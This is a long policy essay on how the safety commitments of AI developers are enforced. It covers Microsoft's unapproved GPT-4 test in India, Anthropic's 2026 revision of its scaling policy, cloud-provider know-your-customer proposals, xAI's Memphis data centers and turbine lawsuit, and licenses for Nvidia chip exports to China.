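In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. This became public in June 2024, when the *New York Times* reported a former OpenAI employee's account. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later reversed itself. Warren and Trahan cited the reversal in August 2024, although Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places it after an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*.

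Earlier clues were ambiguous. In February 2023 Bing's new chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) then found that users in India had encountered Sydney months before, and one had complained about it in November 2022. But Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models", so we can't tell from the complaint alone which model the user was talking to.

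The *New Yorker* investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, added an account of how the news reached OpenAI's directors. Tech Brew reports that the journalists had memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei competes with OpenAI and has a reason to make it look bad, but he left in 2020, so this account can't be based on his notes.

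According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said it "just was kind of completely ignored".

It is less clear what OpenAI's executives knew while the test was running. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance and without telling OpenAI's leadership. If that is right, Microsoft broke the rule and OpenAI did not enforce it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the chatbot's February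 2023 launch that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, and that Microsoft released it anyway.

The India test broke the rule rather than bypassing it, because the rule required a review before any downstream deployment, and testing a model on a search engine's users seems to count as one. Microsoft might have argued that a limited test was not yet a deployment, but it does not seem to have done so in public. Its first response was to deny that GPT-4 was involved.

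Microsoft could do this because it already had the model. Unlike the cryptographic signatures that Sastry and colleagues described, the joint board's approval was only a procedural step, which a team with the model and the servers could skip. The test probably did little direct harm, but the public didn't hear of it for about two years. The absence of reported breaches is therefore weak evidence that companies are following an internal approval rule.

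### What OpenAI's directors and executives heard

OpenAI's nonprofit directors were supposed to oversee the company, but they relied on Altman to tell them what the joint board had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes one case from the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

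This shows that a director could be wrong about which approvals existed until she checked for herself, though not that OpenAI released the other two without approval. She would have been just as misinformed if Altman had made an honest mistake.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a third episode under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) recounts her video deposition, played at the Musk trial in May 2026, in which she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". This was presumably the joint board, since its job was to review new models before release. Her testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because she risked prosecution for lying. But she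 now runs a competing company, and she described a false statement about clearance, which doesn't establish that the model was released without review.

McCauley also testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they were meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm, at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the outcome settles little about the safety reviews.

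### Who reviews releases now

It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models. Both companies now describe other arrangements for deciding on releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group has no veto, and senior management can approve or reject its recommendations. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and can halt a release under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general.

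Microsoft also has a central review, and it reported in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that it had reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service. That review protects Microsoft's customers, but it can't block models that OpenAI sells through Amazon. A joint board would also have become a less natural place to decide on all of OpenAI's releases as OpenAI's commercial ties to Microsoft loosened.

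### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, would need the safeguards of level 3, which include stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the next model would need safeguards that Anthropic does not yet have.

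The promise was appealing because it did not depend on predicting when AI would become dangerous. Anthropic would test its models as they improved, and the results would determine which safeguards it had to put in place. The promise also gave the company a commercial reason to work on safety, since it could not move up a level until the safeguards were ready.

The 2023 policy already allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. Careful readers could therefore see well before 2026 that the pause depended partly on what competitors did.

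Anthropic also changed the requirements themselves. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against some of the most capable insiders. That may have been a reasonable view of what any company could defend against, but the timing illustrates a weakness of self-imposed rules, since a company can revise a requirement just as it is about to apply.

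### The February 2026 revision

Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, removed the automatic pause when safeguards were missing. It divided safety measures into those Anthropic would take whatever others did and those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Many of the strictest safeguards for future models went into the second group. Anthropic promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

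| | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| If the required safeguards are not ready | Pause training or hold back the model | No automatic pause |
| Competitors' behavior | Grounds for an exception | Part of the main test, since a promised delay depends on Anthropic's lead |
| Strictest safeguards | Requirements for Anthropic | Largely recommendations for the industry |
| Reporting | Reports tied to particular models and thresholds | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |

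Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that its thresholds would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were often ambiguous. A model could do well enough on a quick biology test that Anthropic could no longer rule out serious risk, yet the result was not good evidence that the risk was high. Newer models appeared before longer laboratory studies could finish. There was still no federal regulation. Some of the security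 needed at the higher levels, such as protection against the most capable governments, was probably beyond any one company without help from the state. Anthropic said that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

That last point is Anthropic's best argument. A company that has promised to stop unless it meets an impossible standard will be under great pressure to decide that its models fall just below the threshold. An honest statement that the safeguards are incomplete may be more useful to outsiders than a claim of compliance. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, and its regular risk reports should give critics more information than they had before.

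Critics answer that the promise was valuable because it did not depend on competitors. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have argued then that a lone pause achieves little. A commitment gives little protection in a race, when people most wanted it, if it lapses whenever keeping it would mean falling behind. The new conditions for a delay also leave Anthropic to judge whether it is ahead and how large the risk is.

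Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft and welcomed the emphasis on transparency. But he told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He largely accepted Anthropic's description of the problem, and took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

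### What would have made a waiver costly

Microsoft acted in 2022 without the joint board's consent, which it needed, whereas Anthropic needed no outside consent to change its policy. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic's directors approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, but the trust could not veto the changes. In Tsebelis's terms, the only veto player was Anthropic, the company the policy constrained. "Renegotiation" is a poor description of the 2026 revision because Anthropic had no other party to negotiate with.

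Publication would have protected the joint board's rule more than it protected Anthropic's. If OpenAI and Microsoft had published each approval with a date and the model's name, Toner could have checked Altman's account in minutes, and an Indian newspaper could have asked why an unlisted model was answering questions on Bing. Anthropic's policy was public throughout, so everyone could compare the two versions and criticize the change. Anthropic was willing to face that criticism. Publication makes it hard to break a rule secretly, but a company willing to defend its decision can still change the rule.

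Outside members help only if they get their information directly. McCauley and Toner were not OpenAI employees, yet they learned about the India test and the missing approvals from others after the fact. OpenAI has since strengthened this part of its structure by making its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on AI safety for the US government, later joined the board and the committee's work, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Both have the expertise to question a safety report. They would be much harder to bypass if staff had to send them every report before a release and the engineers who put models online could not proceed without the committee's recorded approval.

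The law gives some of these documents more force than the joint board's rules had. In its 2023 submission, Microsoft supported government licensing for the most capable models, and under such a system a company that skipped a review could lose its license. California's milder SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If such a law had applied to OpenAI in 2022 and its framework had included the joint review, releasing a model without that review could have led to a fine, though probably for OpenAI as the developer rather than for Microsoft.

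But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic explained its February revision the day it published it. A law of this kind therefore discourages what Microsoft did in India but still allows revisions like Anthropic's. Deterring those would require an outside party whose consent the company needs before it weakens a safeguard. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have something close to that role for OpenAI's safety committee, but no outside party had it for Anthropic's promise to pause.

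## Cloud providers as overseers, and developers that own their data centers

Anthropic's promise to pause had no outside party to enforce it, and a cloud provider could fill that role. A developer can rewrite its own safety policy, but if it rents its chips, it can't train a model after the provider closes its account. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed using this power to enforce public rules. Their proposals depended on developers renting from companies with no stake in the outcome. Several leading developers did not do so even then, and the number has since grown.

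### Banking rules for compute

American banks must identify their customers and the ultimate owners of customers that are companies, and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that supply computing power. Microsoft, which would have had to comply, had already called for something like this.

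The duties would apply to any customer using more than a set number of computing operations. A provider can estimate that number from its bills, because it charges by the hour for each chip. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), each able to do 10¹⁵ operations per second and busy 40% of the time, would use 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or roughly 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for training runs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at about the level used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached when they wrote.

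The provider would get one warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. Before the customer crossed the threshold, the provider would check the customer's incorporation papers, its directors, anyone who owned at least a quarter of it, and the purpose of the work. The provider would also check the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American technology. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim thought the burden would be small, because orders this large cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team that already knows the customer.

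They also saw an advantage over chip export controls. Once a chip is exported, the seller can't get it back or control how the buyer uses it, whereas a cloud company can end remote access at any time.

From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply. Customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expected some compute customers to try the same thing.

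### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out a larger role for providers, with four jobs. The feasibility ratings in the table are from that paper.

| Job | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 | If the provider and developer are one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, hardware and networks against theft of models | Good against opportunistic attackers, inadequate against expert ones | Still works, because the owner wants to protect its models |
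| Record keeper | Stores data on who used which chips and for how long | High, since billing already needs the data | Works only if an outsider can inspect the records |
| Verifier | Checks the customer's identity, the type of job and the operations used | Likely for large jobs, but not for details of the code or data | The company checks its own statements |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | High for a whole account, but not for one model | The company would have to cut itself off |

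Verification is technically the hardest part of a cloud provider's oversight. A large training run is recognizable because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and the chips exchange a lot of data with one another but little with the internet. Software that looked for such patterns in an academic dataset of more than 3,000 computing jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if false alarms go to a regulator. A provider also can't tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test, or trained on biological data, without seeing code and data that cloud contracts normally keep private. Secure hardware may eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

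Enforcement is technically easy because providers already close accounts, but it needs legal backing. Heim and colleagues wanted rules under which a provider could, for example, refuse a large order until the developer proved it had notified the government. No US law then required a provider to stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

Every job except security depends on the provider's willingness to report customers or refuse them service. Egan and Heim expected most developers to rent computing power because running their own data centers would be impractical. They left open whether the scheme should also cover companies that used their own chips, and thought covering them would probably require new legal authority.

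Heim and colleagues addressed the problem more directly, writing that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use of compute internal. Where the provider and developer were the same company or close partners, they saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggested government inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licenses for providers, and limits on the closest partnerships. These remedies are sensible, but they require a regulator with enough staff and expertise to oversee the data centers itself, and much of the appeal of using cloud companies was that the regulator would not have to do this.

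### The rule that stayed a proposal

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have put part of this into practice. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Their foreign resellers would have needed customer identification programs too. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could have restricted access for foreign users with a record of such attacks.

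The proposal drew on two executive orders. Donald Trump ordered the identity checks on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. Biden ordered the reporting of training runs in 2023, and Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. In a copy from March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. No final version seems to have followed. The department did impose some customer checks on data centers in November 2026, through an export rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

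Even if the rule had been finalized, it would have done little to oversee the leading American developers, because it covered only foreign customers. Microsoft would not have had to report on OpenAI, or Amazon on Anthropic. Biden's order did require American developers to report their own large training runs, and owners of very large computing clusters to disclose the clusters' locations. Those requirements lost their basis when Trump revoked the order. Anyone who forecast in early 2024 that cloud companies would soon check on OpenAI was therefore relying on a rule that was not final and did not apply to OpenAI.

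### Providers with an interest in the customer

A provider that owns part of a developer loses money if it reports a violation that delays the developer's next model. Microsoft and Amazon own shares in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent chips to it. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, though the inquiry was about competition rather than safety.

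A provider can also depend on a customer without owning any of it. OpenAI is Microsoft's biggest cloud customer, so closing its account would be extremely expensive for Microsoft even if Microsoft held no shares in OpenAI. The India test is also a reason to doubt that a provider with a formal role in safety reviews will put those reviews ahead of its own products.

Banks report customers they profit from because the penalties for staying silent can be worse than losing the business. A cloud company with a stake in a developer could therefore keep honest records if falsifying them were a crime and someone audited them. But it would be less likely to use its own judgment against the developer, such as by pausing a suspicious training run before a regulator asked.

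Oversight is also harder when a developer uses several providers, because none of them sees all of its work. OpenAI has agreements with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, and since 2026 from SpaceX. Both developers may simply have needed more chips than one company could supply, and there is no sign that either did this to avoid oversight. But if the customer in the earlier example ran its 10²⁵-operation job at each of ten providers, it would reach the 10²⁶ threshold while each provider saw only a tenth of the total.

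Heim and colleagues thought a developer would find it hard to hide a single training run by splitting it among providers. With the technology of 2024, the chips had to be in the same place, and few providers had enough of them. A new generation of models also needs about ten times the compute of the previous one. If the threshold was just above current models, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers to stay below it. They recommended that providers also track how fast a customer uses compute, which could expose a customer who starts training a model at one provider and finishes at another.

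This works well for one secret training run, but it is less help to a regulator who wants to know a developer's total compute, including what it uses for experiments and for running finished models. Providers could share information with each other, but Egan and Heim pointed out that antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so. The regulator would probably have to collect reports from each provider and add up the figures.

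### Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, built its own data centers rather than relying only on cloud providers. It used Oracle's cloud at least through 2024, but in July of that year it began training on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Colossus 1, its data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The company said it had built the site in 122 days. It then built Colossus 2, also in Memphis.

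By the end of 2025, the two sites held chips with as much total computing power as about 550,000 H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reported that xAI was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s in 2026. For comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 across all the data centers it rented.

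When xAI trains Grok at Colossus, its own data center, no separate company can check who the customer is or refuse service. A know-your-customer scheme that applied only to cloud companies would not cover the training run. Building its own site also got xAI a very large cluster very quickly, so it may not have been trying to avoid oversight.

In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A know-your-customer scheme would therefore cover Anthropic's use of Colossus but not xAI's own. Because SpaceX competes with Anthropic, it may be more willing than Amazon to report a violation, though doing so would put a lot of rent at risk. Anthropic also has a reason not to let a competitor inspect what it runs there.

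### Gas turbines in Memphis

A developer that rents data center capacity leaves the power supply to its provider. xAI, which owns its data center, had to find its own electricity, and this added several parties that could stop or delay it.

One was the local grid. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility that supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts for Colossus 1 in November 2024, months after training had begun. Instead of waiting for a grid connection, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, but burning gas on that scale ordinarily requires an air permit.

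Local officials treated the turbines as exempt as long as each stayed in place for less than a year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, photographed 35 of them from the air. The Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 in July 2025, about a year after the data center started up. The permit requirement limited how many turbines could stay but did not delay the launch.

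### Southaven and the lawsuit

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. This could have been jurisdiction shopping, though the site was also close to the data center. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

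xAI began with 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Meanwhile, the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that turbines of this kind need permits before they can run. Nearly two weeks after that ruling, a reporter's drone with a thermal camera filmed xAI's turbines running (Simon, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, 2026).

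The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary on April 14, 2026, over 27 turbines that could generate at least 495 megawatts. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's lawyers, the plant is half a mile from homes and could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged figure at more than 5,000 tons. Turbines added since the complaint may explain part of the difference.

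The NAACP wants the court to make xAI stop running turbines without permits, install the best available pollution controls and pay penalties. In May it also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply before a trial. Residents have sued separately over the noise.

Mississippi had in effect waived the permit requirement for xAI without the agreement of people living nearby, but the NAACP could still sue because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens enforce it. When Microsoft and OpenAI dropped a clause from their contract, nobody outside the two companies had a comparable right to object.

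xAI and the federal government both tried to remove that right. The company argued that the states have "primary responsibility" for air quality and that only the executive branch can enforce federal law, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. In June 2026 the US Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer also asked the court to dismiss the case. The governor wrote of "vital state and national interests". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), from a site that mostly summarizes other outlets, says that xAI also told a federal appeals court that the military uses Grok for targeting.

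On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). That month the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30, Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted, and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She also upheld citizens' right to sue.

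This leaves xAI without one of its main defenses, but Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, and neither October ruling ordered it to turn anything off.

The possible fines probably matter less to xAI than an order to stop. The maximum fine is $124,426 per day for each violation, which comes to about $45 million a year for a single violation, or about $1.2 billion if all 27 turbines are counted separately. Anthropic's rent alone could be $15 billion a year. An injunction could cut off much of the power to Colossus 2, including the part that Anthropic rents. So far, though, xAI has roughly tripled the number of turbines during the permit dispute.

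A forecast of how quickly xAI can add computing power should take these permits into account, but they should have almost no weight in a forecast about AI safety, because an air regulator can't refuse a permit on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The dispute has at least made the site easier to monitor. Court filings have disclosed the number of turbines and their capacity, and a drone showed when they were running. This helps outsiders estimate how much computing xAI can do, but not what it is training.

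### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. (The data do not cover every owner, and the method compares chips by their peak speed, so the exact shares are approximate.)

The government could reach most of the world's supply by dealing with five companies, all of them American, which could make it easier to regulate AI through data centers. But two of the five, Google and Meta, also develop leading AI models, and together they own about a third of the world total. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own only about half of the 71%, and two of those three own shares in their largest AI customers.

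The figures also show that xAI is an exception and that developers in general have not rushed to stop renting. xAI's two Colossus sites held only about 3% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI grew from 200 megawatts in 2023 to 1,900 in 2025 while renting most of its capacity. Meta has moved toward renting, signing large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. Google and Meta already owned large data centers when researchers proposed these schemes, and xAI has since joined them.

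The table uses the estimates in Epoch AI's May 2026 article, which are rough, especially for Google and Meta.

| Developer | Computing power at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Where it comes from | Is the provider independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented | Partly, since Microsoft and Amazon own shares in it |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Mostly rented | Partly, since Amazon and Google are investors |
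| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own | No |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under 2 million | Google's own | No |
| Meta | Part of the 2.3 million it owns | Mostly its own | No, except for what it rents |

The assumption that the cloud provider is independent of the developer therefore fails for xAI, Google and Meta, and is doubtful for OpenAI and Anthropic. It holds best for smaller developers and foreign companies that rent from a large American cloud. The provider can afford to lose such a customer and may know little about it.

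Know-your-customer checks are still useful. If an unknown company suddenly ordered 50,000 chips, a check could reveal who was behind it before training began. But the government already knows who the best-known developers are, such as OpenAI. It needs to know what they are training and whether they have followed the rules, and it would have to require that information from them directly, whether or not they rent computing power.

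OpenAI and Anthropic could still become harder to oversee through their cloud providers. OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, at least five times what it had in 2025. If it builds and owns much of that capacity, as xAI did, the partial check from its cloud providers will cover less of its work.

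## Nvidia's bargain over chip licenses for China

OpenAI and xAI can buy or rent as many of Nvidia's best chips as they can afford and Nvidia can supply, but Nvidia needs a US government license to ship the same chips to China. Forecasts of Chinese AI often assumed that officials would keep refusing these licenses, which seemed safe while presidents of both parties treated chip controls as a matter of national security. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to license one chip in return for a share of the sales. Four months later he offered to license a much stronger chip for a larger share, but few of the stronger chips had reached mainland China by late 2026 because the Chinese government was holding them up.

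### How the licenses worked

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS generally reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them unless the exporter could persuade it to make an exception. For large sales to Chinese internet companies, this was effectively a ban.

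BIS used total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips needed a license. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection in the A800 and H800 to avoid the requirement, but BIS dropped the connection test in 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. Chinese companies still wanted it because it had fast memory, which helps with running a finished model.

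Each of these chips was a legal bypass, because the thresholds left room for a weaker chip that was still worth buying.

### Fifteen percent of H20 sales

In April 2025 the government closed this gap by requiring a license for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell.

The block lasted about three months. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) connects its end to the wider trade war. China had stopped exporting rare earths in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. It produces around 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which car makers and weapons makers depend on. Washington first added more export controls, including on chip design software and airplane parts, and then withdrew several of them so that China would resume its exports. In July it signaled that it would license the H20 too. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, told Gordon that the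 government's share of the sales was an add-on to that truce.

Ruwitch reported in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) that Trump, at a press conference on August 11, said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of H20 sales in China, and Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said Nvidia should pay "because I'm giving you a release". Nvidia's competitor AMD reportedly accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump also suggested that he might allow a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's leading generation of chips, for 30% to 50%.

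Nvidia had good reason to accept, because it would keep 85% of the revenue from sales it could not otherwise make, including some of stock it had already written off. The payment's benefit to national security is unclear, since a chip is equally useful to a Chinese laboratory whether or not Nvidia has paid Washington.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia ever paid the 15%. A spokesperson would not confirm the figure to Ruwitch, and the agreement's legal basis was unclear. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had issued no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so 15% would have been about $7.5 million.

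### A stronger chip for 25%

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the U.S. government taking a 25% share. The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, but by BIS's measure it has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20.

BIS wrote the decision into its rules on January 15, 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026), BIS would now review applications for customers in China and Macau case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

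| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share for the US government | Review under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,400 | 4,000 | 15%, agreed in August 2025 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | 25% | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | 25% | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | 30% to 50%, suggested for a weaker version | Presumption of denial |

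AMD's chip falls less than 1% below the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS may have had security reasons for setting the limit there, but officials appear to have chosen the chips first and the number afterward.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chips, and that the sale won't delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for equally good or better chips. Chinese customers together may buy at most half as much of a product as American customers do. The exporter must also check the buyer's identity and physical security, and give BIS a list of anyone in China, Russia or several other countries who will use the chips remotely. Egan and Heim proposed much the same duties for cloud companies, and in both cases the seller doing the checking profits from the sale.

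BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, so each license could cover a very large order. The change also took effect without public comment, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rulemaking procedures. People who had relied on the old presumption of denial therefore had no formal chance to object beforehand.

### Why the chips travel through the United States

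The 15% deal had a constitutional problem. Article I provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a fee for a service. Nvidia's 15% payment would also rise with the value of the chips it sold. A 2018 statute also forbids the government from charging for processing export licenses.

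Import tariffs are legal, however, and the government turned the H200 charge into one. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chip could go straight from there to a customer in Asia. Under the new arrangement, it first enters the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff. A laboratory then tests the chip, and Nvidia exports it to China under its license. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes collecting the tariff as the purpose of the detour.

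The January rule makes it hard to avoid routing the chips through the United States. An independent laboratory there must check every shipment against the license application before it leaves. Re-exports to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

A court might still find that a duty on goods passing through to China is in effect an export tax. But the company that paid the duty would ordinarily have to bring the case, and Nvidia had little reason to challenge the arrangement that got it the licenses.

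The government has probably collected some money this time. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25% tariff on that amount would come to $600 million, or less if customs officials valued the chips below their sale price.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

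The Chinese government began discouraging purchases almost as soon as Washington allowed them. In July 2025, after an American official suggested building location tracking into chips to catch smugglers, Chinese regulators called in Nvidia to ask whether the H20 posed security risks. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. In August, Chinese officials warned companies doing government-related work against using Nvidia's chips. Wang told Gordon that guidelines like these would not stop Chinese technology companies from buying, because they badly needed the chips.

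He was right that the Chinese companies needed the chips, but their government stopped most of the purchases. By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

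That month, *The Information* reported that Chinese officials were telling companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, which means running finished models.

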